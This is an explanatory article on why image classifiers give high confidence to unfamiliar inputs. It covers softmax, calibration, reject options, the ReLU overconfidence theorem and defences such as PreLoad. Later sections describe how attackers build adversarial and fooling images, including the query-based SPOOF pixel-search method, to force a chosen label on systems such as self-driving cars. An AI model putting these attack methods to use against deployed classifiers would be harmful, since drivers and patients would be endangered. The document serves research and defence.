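# Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs: how attackers exploit it, and what is at stake in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis

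## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and the decision to act

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It might label a road sign as a stop sign, or a mole as a melanoma. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using many adjustable numbers. Engineers tune these numbers on labelled examples until the network's labels match the ones people gave. The classifier also gives each label a confidence, a number between zero and one, which the surrounding system can use to decide whether to act on the label or defer to a person or a backup. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) say in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector reports low confidence, and that a diagnosis network should pass low-confidence cases to a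 doctor.

When a picture shows something outside the classifier's list of labels, the classifier must still return one of them, and it often does so with high confidence. These errors happen by accident, but attackers can also exploit them. Someone who can make an unrelated object pass for a stop sign may get it past the check that should have stopped it. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace the weakness to the "closed-set assumption": engineers commonly build a classifier as if every future input will come from the same source as its training data.

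### From pixels to a confidence

Take a classifier with three classes: stop sign, yield sign and speed limit. It receives a camera image of a stop sign as a grid of numbers, which the network multiplies and adds through its layers to produce one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. Suppose the logits are 6 for stop, 2 for yield and 0 for speed limit. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit as its label, so it returns "stop sign".

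The confidence takes one more step. A function called softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For a class k with logit z_k, the probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)).

With the logits above, the three exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 1, and their total is 411.8. Dividing each exponential by the total gives 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The largest, 0.980, is the softmax confidence.

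Now suppose the camera supplies an image of a red and white beach ball, which fits none of the classes, and the logits are 4, −3 and −4, all lower than they were for the real sign. Softmax turns them into 0.9988, 0.0009 and 0.0003. The three probabilities must still add up to one, because the formula has no fourth output for "none of these". The ball gets a higher confidence than the sign did because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Subtracting 100 from all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so any evidence of a bad fit that the low scores might have given an engineer is lost in the division. With three classes, the confidence cannot fall below one third.

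Real networks behave much like this invented one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network that recognized handwritten digits with an error rate under 2%. Its average confidence was 91% on random noise and 92% on typeset characters from another collection. They attribute this partly to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a great deal.

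This overconfidence also comes partly from what training rewards. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a network trained on cats and dogs has to learn only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane has a feature that counts towards "dog", the network may label it a dog with high confidence, because training never required the network to learn what makes an airplane different from both animals.

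### What counts as unfamiliar

Such an input is usually called an outlier, or an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. It comes from a different source than the training data and usually belongs to none of the classes. An in-distribution input is the kind that engineers trained the classifier on. The idea of an outlier is older than neural networks. Salehi and colleagues quote a 1969 definition in which outliers "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest of the sample, and they note that someone still has to decide how to measure the deviation and how large it must be to count as marked.

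An input from a new source can still have a right label, as with a blurred photograph of a dog or a chest X-ray from a hospital that contributed no training images. Researchers call this a covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the class itself is new. A classifier should ideally still label the blurred dog as a dog, but any label it gives the beach ball is a mistake.

Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For a classifier of lung diseases, a near outlier might be a disease missing from its list, imaged on the same scanner, and a far outlier might be a picture of a knee. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for programs that detect outliers, defines near outliers as differing only in meaning and far outliers as differing in visual style too. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), applies a similar rule to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs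 in ten classes such as airplanes and trucks. Pictures of bottles and apples count as near, and pictures of house numbers and textures count as far. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that resemblance is hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues instead sort its outliers by how hard they are to detect. Near outliers on ImageNet are therefore harder to catch by definition. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds that even the usual sets of near outliers may be too easy, since in practice an outlier can share nearly everything with the training data, such as a familiar face with an expression that was not among the classes.

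### Why good calibration does not help

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In the standard illustration, from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A classifier is overconfident when its reported confidence is higher than the chance that its label is right.

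In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deep one was more accurate but far too confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images, and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Calibration has since improved somewhat. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some newer families of networks, it worsens only slowly as the inputs move away from the training data.

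None of this applies to the beach ball, because calibration is an average over a population of inputs. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution. A classifier could give every beach ball a confidence of 0.999 and still be perfectly calibrated on road signs, because the average includes no beach balls. When an input belongs to no class, no label can be right, so any confidence our classifier reports is too high, even its minimum of one third.

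Rescaling does not fix the example either. With a temperature of 2, the confidence for the stop sign falls from 0.980 to 0.844 and the confidence for the ball falls from 0.999 to 0.954, which is still higher. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* does not resolve the problem either, because it compares confidence with accuracy under shift, and that comparison is useful only where a correct label exists.

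### When to act and when to hand over

A reject option is a rule for when a system declines to decide and hands the input to a person or a fallback. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of such rules to 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out the best one based on how bad each possible outcome would be.

The derivation is short. Say that a wrong action costs C, a handover costs r, and a correct action costs nothing. If the label is right with probability p, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, while handing over costs r whatever the truth may be. Acting is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × C is less than r, that is, when

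p > 1 − r/C.

Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 1,000 units and a handover a loss of 5. The threshold is then 1 − 5/1,000 = 0.995, so the system should act only if its estimated chance of error is below 1 in 200.

The system's confidence is 0.980 for the picture of the real stop sign, so acting on it has an expected loss of 20. Handing it over has a loss of only 5, so the system does that. For the picture of the ball, the confidence is 0.999 and the expected loss appears to be 1, so the system acts. But no label was right for the ball, so the true loss is the full 1,000.

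The failure comes from applying Chow's rule to softmax confidence, which is only an estimate of the true probability the rule requires. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that these probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. A calibrated estimate may be good enough for familiar inputs, but a few outliers can make it inadequate. Suppose the classifier reports 0.999 for each of 1,000 genuine signs and gets 999 of them right. Acting on all of them costs 1,000 and handing them all over costs 5,000, so the threshold correctly favours acting. If the classifier also mistakes ten beach balls for signs at the same confidence, acting on everything produces eleven errors at a cost of 11,000, while handing everything over costs 5,050. Handing over is now the better policy, but the threshold still favours acting because the confidence scores are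 the same as before.

Raising the threshold would reject this ball, but it would also send more real signs to the fallback, and a system that hands over nearly everything is of little use to a driver or a hospital. Any threshold below one would also still let some unfamiliar inputs through. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common type of network, confidence approaches certainty as inputs move farther from the training data in almost any direction.

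A classifier can decline to decide for two reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues call it ambiguity rejection when the input lies where the classifier cannot reliably tell the classes apart, and novelty rejection when the input is too unlike anything in the training data. A threshold on softmax confidence suits ambiguity, because a half-hidden sign that could be "stop" or "yield" gets two similar logits and a low confidence. It is less suited to novelty, because a network trained only to map pictures to labels has no record of which pictures are common. Li and colleagues show that uncertainty scores can fail to separate ambiguity from novelty. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have more than one defensible label. Networks trained on ImageNet assign high uncertainty to these familiar photographs, and uncertainty scores then distinguish them from real outliers little better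 than chance.

Engineers can therefore add an OOD detector, which scores how familiar each input looks and rejects those that score below a threshold. Some detectors compute this score from the softmax confidence or the logits. Others compare the network's internal features with those of the training images, or run as a separate filter before the classifier.

### What an attacker can choose

An attacker who wants a car to brake for a stop sign that is not there needs the system to produce the false label with high confidence. If the confidence is 0.7, the system hands over control and the cost is 5, but at 0.999 it brakes and the cost is 1,000. Overconfidence therefore matters more here than a raised error rate alone. Once the confidence passes the threshold for acting, raising it further does not change the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*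 (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

An attacker can take a familiar input, such as a photograph of a yield sign, and alter it so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The result is called an adversarial example. Researchers usually limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow to any pixel. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, which is too little for most people to notice. The attacker can also start from an outlier, either finding one that already receives a high confidence or altering one until it does. An outlier altered in this way is called an OOD adversarial example.

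The input an attacker starts from affects how much the attack has to overcome. With a yield sign, the attack must push the correct label's logit below another label's, which isn't necessary with a beach ball because the classifier has no correct label for it.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose. Every label is wrong for an outlier, so an untargeted attack only has to raise the confidence above the threshold. A targeted attack is harder but usually more useful to the attacker, because a car that mistakes a poster for a stop sign acts differently from one that mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

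Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network and can calculate how each pixel affects each logit. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, and has to work from those or practise on a substitute network and hope that the result carries over. White-box attacks are the harder test of a defence. A defence that fails against them may still stop an outsider using printed images, but that would need to be demonstrated on the actual product. Accidental errors, laboratory attacks and attacks on systems in use are different kinds of evidence, and none can substitute for another.

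### Two measures of detection

Two numbers appear in nearly all work on detecting outliers. To illustrate both, suppose a system uses softmax confidence as its familiarity score and gives ten images the following scores.

| Images | Reported confidence |
|---|---|
| Five road signs | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.70 |
| Five outliers | 0.98, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of outliers that the system accepts when engineers set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. With only five signs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to 0.70. Three of the five outliers reach that threshold, so the FPR95 is 60%.

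AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen outlier, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table contains 25 pairs of one sign and one outlier. The sign at 0.99 scores higher than all five outliers, the next three signs score higher than four each, and the sign at 0.70 scores higher than two. The sign therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 76%.

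A single low score can affect the FPR95 much more than the AUROC. If the lowest-scoring sign had scored 0.88 instead of 0.70, the FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%, while the AUROC would rise only from 76% to 84%.

Real results are close to those in the invented table. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC for softmax confidence of 76% on near outliers and 85% on far ones. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet and found that logit-based detectors had an average FPR95 of over 60%, meaning they let most outliers through. Hendrycks and Gimpel got better results on an easier task. Their digit classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits mostly scored even higher. Softmax confidence can therefore rank inputs fairly well even when it is a poor estimate of the chance of being right.

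Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers define the measure differently. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) and Li and colleagues define it as above, but Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the system rejects when it detects 95% of outliers, which for the ten images is 80% instead of 60%. The AUROC is the same under both definitions.

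Both measures average over outliers that researchers took from a collection, but an attacker doesn't have to pick at random. Of the five outliers in the table, an attacker would send the one at 0.98, which scored higher than all but one of the signs.

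## Why neural networks are confident far from their training data

The logits behind the beach ball's confidence of 0.999 were made up for the example. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a large family of real networks, multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by a large enough factor brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes. Their proof depends only on the kind of function the network computes, not on what the network has learned.

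### The proof

The theorem covers ReLU networks, named after the rectified linear unit. This unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so it works like an on-off switch. The rest of the network mostly multiplies numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and adds constants. Many image classifiers fit this description, including ones with convolutional layers, pooling and shortcut connections (residual layers).

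If every switch stays in its current position, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A function of this form is called affine. The switches flip as the input changes, but N switches have at most 2^N settings, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, and the network is affine on each of them.

A network with one input x, two classes A and B, and two ReLUs is small enough to write out. Let the gap between the logit of A and the logit of B be

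gap = 0.3 × max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, 0.5 − x) + 0.2.

Below x = 0, only the second ReLU is on, and the gap is 2x − 0.8. Between 0 and 0.5, both are on, and the gap is 2.3x − 0.8. Above 0.5, only the first is on, and the gap is 0.3x + 0.2. The network therefore picks B below about 0.35 and A above it. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, no training example tested the network's answer at x = 30, but the formula 0.3x + 0.2 still applies there.

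The proof now follows the ray traced by multiplying some input x by a factor α that grows from zero. For an image, zero is a black picture. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. In the small network, the ray to the right enters its last region at 0.5.

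In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. Here v_k is the list of weights for class k, a_k is a constant, and v_k · x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Let k be the class with the largest weighted sum. Its lead over any other class l is

α(v_k · x − v_l · x) + (a_k − a_l).

The first bracket is positive, so the lead grows linearly with α. The confidence in class k equals 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in that sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

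The theorem's one condition is that no two of the lists v_1, v_2 and so on are identical in any region. If the two leading classes had the same list, the gap between their scores would stay fixed as the input moved farther away. With constants that differ by 0.2, the confidence would never rise above 0.55. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical lists in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. A region that had them would be an exception only for the inputs inside it. They prove the result for "almost any" direction because in a few directions two classes tie exactly for the largest weighted sum. A direction picked at random has zero probability of being one of these.

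The proof does not determine which class wins. It need not be one that a person would find even remotely plausible.

### Temperature only moves the problem outwards

In the small network, the gap is 0.3x + 0.2 for x above 0.5, and softmax with two classes turns a gap g into a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The table shows the confidence with and without temperature scaling at a temperature of 10, which divides the gap by 10.

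| x | Gap | Confidence | Gap at temperature 10 | Confidence at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 106 | 32 | above 0.9999 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| 306 | 92 | above 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

The higher temperature lowers the confidence at x = 30 from 0.9999 to 0.72, but the confidence rises to 0.96 by x = 106 and to 0.9999 by x = 306. Any other fixed temperature gives the same pattern, because dividing the positive slope of the gap by a positive constant leaves it positive. The higher temperature also lowers the confidence at x = 1, where the training data are, almost to the minimum of one half.

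A reject option fails for the same reason, and Hein and colleagues conclude that adjusting a ReLU network's output scores cannot solve the problem. The theorem still applies to networks trained with CEDA and ACET, their own methods for reducing overconfidence.

### A classifier that becomes unsure far away

Not every classifier has this defect. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example x_l contributes a bump centred on itself, and the logit of class k is a weighted sum of the bumps:

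f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl × exp(−γ × (distance from x to x_l)²).

γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and the weights c_kl determine how much each example counts for or against each class. Far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero, so every logit is too. Softmax turns nearly equal logits into nearly equal probabilities, so with K classes the confidence is close to 1/K.

Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let M be the largest of these totals. Then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

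r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(M / ln(1 + Kε)).

With three classes, γ = 1, M = 10 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 5.82, so beyond a distance of about 2.4 the confidence is at most 0.343. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the distance only to about 2.85. The theorem thus shows that a classifier can use softmax without being confident far from its training data, so the overconfidence comes from the architecture. In 2018 Hein and colleagues described a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

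### Why images need a further explanation

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images. The theorem involves multiplying an input by ever larger numbers, but pixel values cannot exceed 255, or 1 after the usual rescaling, so the result soon stops being a valid image.

Other inputs, such as time, can grow without limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that take a brain scan and a time as input and predict the state of the disease at that time. The paper reports that predictions reach their limiting behaviour at practical horizons, such as a few years past the observations supplied to the model.

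Hein and colleagues tested whether networks are also overconfident on outliers whose pixel values stay within the valid range. They took images of random noise and looked for the smallest factor by which they could multiply each one to bring a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the multiplied images had values above the valid maximum, so the researchers lowered those values to the maximum. For each network, at least 98.7% of the corrected images still got a confidence above 95%. High-confidence outliers are therefore easy to build even within the valid range, but few outliers that a camera records would look like these. Multiplying random noise by 8.1 and capping it at the maximum leaves nearly nine values in ten at full brightness.

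Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object to applying the scaling argument to images. Scaling up an image's pixel values mainly makes it brighter, and they ask whether a brighter handwritten digit should count as an outlier. Scaling looks like the obvious way to create an outlier only when the example is a textbook plot with two inputs.

Pearce and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an ordinary outlier can still get high confidence. Both involve the network's final features, which are the values it computes just before its logits. An outlier's features may extrapolate, meaning that they lie further out on the confident side than those of most training images, as in the theorem. They may instead overlap with the features of a familiar image. In that case, the network has already discarded whatever distinguished the two images, and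 no score computed from the features can recover it. Pearce and colleagues mention a network trained on clothing that confused ankle boots with digits.

Pearce and colleagues measured the two effects by training a common 18-layer network on one of five small image collections and using the other four as outliers. A score based on softmax reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score that estimated how common an input's final features were among the training images reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gain to extrapolation and ambiguous training images, and the remaining 7.4 points short of a perfect score to overlap. The split depends on how accurate their estimate was, since any error in it also counts as overlap. Still, the split suggests that the theorem describes the smaller part of the problem for ordinary images.

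Overlap naturally results when training rewards only the features that separate the known classes, as with Li and colleagues' airplane and dog. A large red area may be enough to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but a red and white beach ball also has one. If the training set contains no beach balls, no training error lowers the ball's logit for "stop".

Richer features reduce the overlap. When Pearce and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on one of five specialised datasets, the softmax score's AUROC averaged 99.5%. But the test was easy, because the datasets included satellite images, flowers and pets, which have little in common.

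### Networks with normalisation layers

Many recent image classifiers are transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. Transformers normally contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value and divides the result by their standard deviation. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. Dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the input is not an affine operation, so the theorem does not cover these networks. The mechanism behind the theorem also fails, because multiplying the input by a large factor no longer makes the values in later layers grow.

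Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, explain that layer normalisation stops confidence from tending to 1, because that would require the logit gap to grow without limit and everything after a layer normalisation stays bounded. They add that batch normalisation, a related operation common in older image networks, gives no such protection. In use, it normally shifts and scales by fixed numbers stored during training, so a very distant input still produces very large values.

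*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives a fuller analysis using infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that makes the outcome of training calculable. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets, but a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. Small real networks fitted to simple curves behaved the same way. Outside the range of the data, the plain network continued the last trend it had learned, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

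Ziomek and colleagues also prove that the bound depends on training. For any output size, however large, some weight settings that fit a training set perfectly will produce it, even with layer normalisation, so the bound for a given network may be very high. Their main theorem also assumes a squared-error loss on numerical targets, whereas classifiers normally train on their softmax probabilities.

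A bounded gap can still be large. Between two classes, a gap of 9.2 gives a confidence of 0.9999, and ordinary training can produce larger gaps. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on familiar CIFAR-10 images, which requires a lead of at least 11.5 over all the other classes combined. Layer normalisation therefore rules out a confidence that climbs towards 1 along every ray, but the confidence could level off at 0.4 or at 0.9999.

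### What happens on ordinary unfamiliar images

On average, networks are less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, although the theorem might suggest the opposite. The table combines results for normally trained networks from Hein and colleagues and from *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence* (Qadeer, Chau and colleagues, 2021). Nobody had altered the unfamiliar images to raise the networks' confidence.

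| Measured by | Training data | Outliers | Average confidence on familiar data | Average confidence on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.991 | 0.821 |
| Hein and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | 0.991 | 0.654 |
| Hein and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.949 | 0.800 |
| Hein and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Blurred noise | 0.949 | 0.825 |
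| Qadeer and colleagues, 18-layer network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.959 | 0.863 |
| Qadeer and colleagues, newer design | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.982 | 0.845 |

The drop explains why softmax confidence detects outliers better than chance, but an average of 0.80 or 0.86 is still far too high for pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. An average also doesn't show the most overconfident predictions. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) plots the confidence of standard networks on clear outliers and finds a long tail of overconfident predictions, which are the ones that pass a high threshold.

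This drop in confidence is not dependable. When Qadeer and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, its confidence was close to 100% on random noise and on plain images of a single shade. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found 91% confidence on noise with another digit classifier, while Hein and colleagues measured 46%. The three experiments are not strictly comparable, because Hein and colleagues blurred their noise and penalised large weights during training, which is known to reduce confidence. Even so, knowing that a network classifies digits is not enough to predict how confident it will be on noise.

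The same drop in confidence can accompany very different levels of accuracy. Qadeer and colleagues compared three kinds of unfamiliar input on which a network's average confidence was the same, 0.863. Accuracy was 11% on house numbers, to which the network's labels did not apply, about what guessing would give. It was 25% on CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 47% on CIFAR-10 images faded towards a single shade. An engineer who tuned a confidence threshold on the faded images would therefore greatly overestimate the network's accuracy on the house numbers.

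Pearce and colleagues attribute the usual drop in confidence on outliers to how features respond to patterns. A feature has a large value when the input contains the pattern it detects, such as a curve or a patch of fur. An outlier contains fewer of these patterns, or odd combinations of them, so its final features tend to be smaller. Smaller features produce smaller logits with smaller gaps between them, which lowers confidence just as a higher temperature would. To test this explanation, the researchers generated about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels and ran them through a digit classifier. The patterns classified with the highest confidence all contained traces of digits.

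Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, find a more general tendency for a network's output to drift towards one constant answer as images or texts become less familiar. This is the best answer the network could give without using the input. For a classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to that class's share of the training data, so each of ten equally common classes gets 0.1. The researchers observed the drift on eight datasets, in image networks and a text transformer, with and without normalisation layers. They argue that the signal from an unfamiliar input fades as it passes through the layers, until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output.

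This is compatible with the theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. The theorem concerns inputs multiplied until they leave the box. Kang and colleagues kept their images inside the box and made them unfamiliar by rotating or blurring them, adding noise, or replacing photographs with sketches. The same network can become more confident under the first kind of change and less confident under the second. Their tests also mostly concern inputs that still have a right label, such as a sketch of a known object, so they tell us less about inputs without one, such as beach balls. And the drift is often incomplete, as with the networks that gave house numbers a confidence of 0.80, far above 0.1.

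Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they blurred photographs of faces, a network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant, but when they added speckled noise, it moved away from the constant and guessed higher ages. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In another exception, adversarial examples made from digits produced larger features instead of smaller ones and moved the outputs further from the constant, possibly because the attack aligns the input with the network's weights. A tendency that holds for accidental outliers may therefore reverse when someone chooses the input on purpose.

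Where the drift does occur, it can trigger a handover. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action, which was 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, picking a label blindly earns −3.5 on average, so a network that drifts towards the constant answer will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images grew less familiar, whereas a standard classifier almost never did.

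### An extra class that wins far away

To fix the behaviour that the theorem describes, Rashid and colleagues proposed PreLoad, which gives the classifier an extra class for "none of these". PreLoad computes this class's logit from the squares of the final features, each multiplied by a positive weight, so it eventually outgrows the other classes' logits, which grow linearly. An ordinary extra class might still lose to another class, because its logit would also grow linearly.

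Suppose the extra logit in the small network is 0.01x² − 3 in the last region. At x = 1 it is −2.99 and makes almost no difference. At x = 30 it is 6, against 9.2 for class A, and the confidence in A is still 0.96. The two logits cross at about x = 38, and by x = 50 the confidence in A has fallen to 0.001. Rashid and colleagues prove that with this construction the confidence in the original classes cannot tend to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, under much the same condition as before, they also prove that the extra class eventually overtakes the original classes in almost every direction. Neither proof determines where the crossing happens, and in the example the network still makes a very confident error at 30 times the range of the training data.

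They also train the extra class on 300,000 assorted images, so that the network learns to recognise ordinary outliers. The next table gives the FPR95 of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The far-away inputs are random noise multiplied by 10,000, and the ordinary outliers come from six collections.

| Method | FPR95, far-away noise | FPR95, ordinary outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51% |
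| Estimate of how common the features are | 0% | 38% |
| Extra class with a linear logit | 20% | 6% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6% |

Squaring the features thus fixes the failures on far-away noise that the linear version had in some training runs. On ordinary images, squaring has no measurable benefit, and the improvement comes from adding an extra class and training it on outliers. When Rashid and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, PreLoad still accepted 26% of the ordinary outliers.

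PreLoad therefore relies on training outliers that resemble those the system will encounter, and its guarantee applies only when the features become large. A beach ball whose features overlap with those of a stop sign produces the same logits as the sign, including the extra logit, so PreLoad accepts both or rejects both. An attacker could try to create such an overlap, and Rashid and colleagues left training on adversarial examples to future work.

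## How an attacker turns an unrelated image into a chosen label

Four years before Hein and colleagues published their theorem, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made meaningless pictures that image classifiers labelled with near certainty. They called these pictures "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The researchers had hoped their program would draw pictures people could recognise, but it produced static and abstract patterns.

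### Fooling images

The program imitated evolution by altering images at random, running each one through a network, and keeping the image that had received the highest confidence so far for each class. This was a black-box attack because it needed only the network's outputs. The program stored each image either as separate pixel values, starting from random noise, or as a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position. Such formulas tend to produce symmetry and repetition.

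Within 50 generations, every run produced unrecognisable images that a digit classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, for all ten digits. AlexNet, a well-known network for ImageNet's thousand classes, was harder to fool. Its median confidence was 88% for patterned images after 5,000 generations, but only 22% for images stored pixel by pixel after 20,000. Still, for 45 classes the program found a pixel-by-pixel image that scored 99% or more.

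Many of the patterned images contained a few features of their class. The one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Some images repeated a feature many times, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues infer that networks tend to learn the parts of objects rather than how the parts fit together. They also point out that a classifier divides all possible images among its classes, so the set of images it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the set of starfish photographs.

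An attacker with no access to the target network might prepare the images on a substitute. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with two ImageNet networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. The two gave the same label to 64% of the fooling images, but both were more than 99% confident on only 6%. AlexNet and a network of a different design gave the same label to only about one in five.

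Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on AlexNet and on two later networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler attack, called SPOOF, which starts from a black image. At each step it sets one colour channel of one pixel, both chosen at random, to a random value, and keeps the change only if the network's confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the thousand classes when each attack could query the network 50,000 times per class.

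| Network | Patterned images | Images evolved pixel by pixel | SPOOF | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.8% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 3.6% |

The poor result for pixel-by-pixel images in 2014 was mostly due to too few queries. With the original budget of 8,000 queries per class, Gupta and colleagues got a median confidence of 26% on AlexNet, close to the old figure. With 50,000, they got 99.9%. ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three models to fool with unpatterned images, so its layer normalisation evidently did not keep its confidence well below 1.

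The replication is recent, but it used older networks such as ViT-B/16, which dates from 2020, so the largest image models of 2025 and 2026 may behave differently. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) attacked a different kind of model, CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They found single images that scored highly for many different texts, even though to a person the images were unrecognisable or unrelated to the texts.

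One defence is to collect fooling images and train the network to assign them to a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the digit classifier for 15 rounds, and after every round evolution still found new images that scored 99.99%. On AlexNet, one round lowered the median confidence from 88% to 12%, but only when the new class held seven times as many images as an ordinary one. After Gupta and colleagues retrained their networks, patterned images still reached a median of 84% on AlexNet, and SPOOF reached at least 97% on all three networks when allowed 150,000 queries per class. Their retraining clearly worked in one case, ResNet-50 against images evolved pixel by pixel, where the median fell to 3%.

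### What an unaltered outlier cannot do

Static and near-black images are of little use to an attacker whose picture must show something recognizable, such as a company logo or a harmless photograph. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) explains that submitting an ordinary outlier and hoping for a confident error is a weak attack, because the model's confidence is often too low and the attacker can't choose the label.

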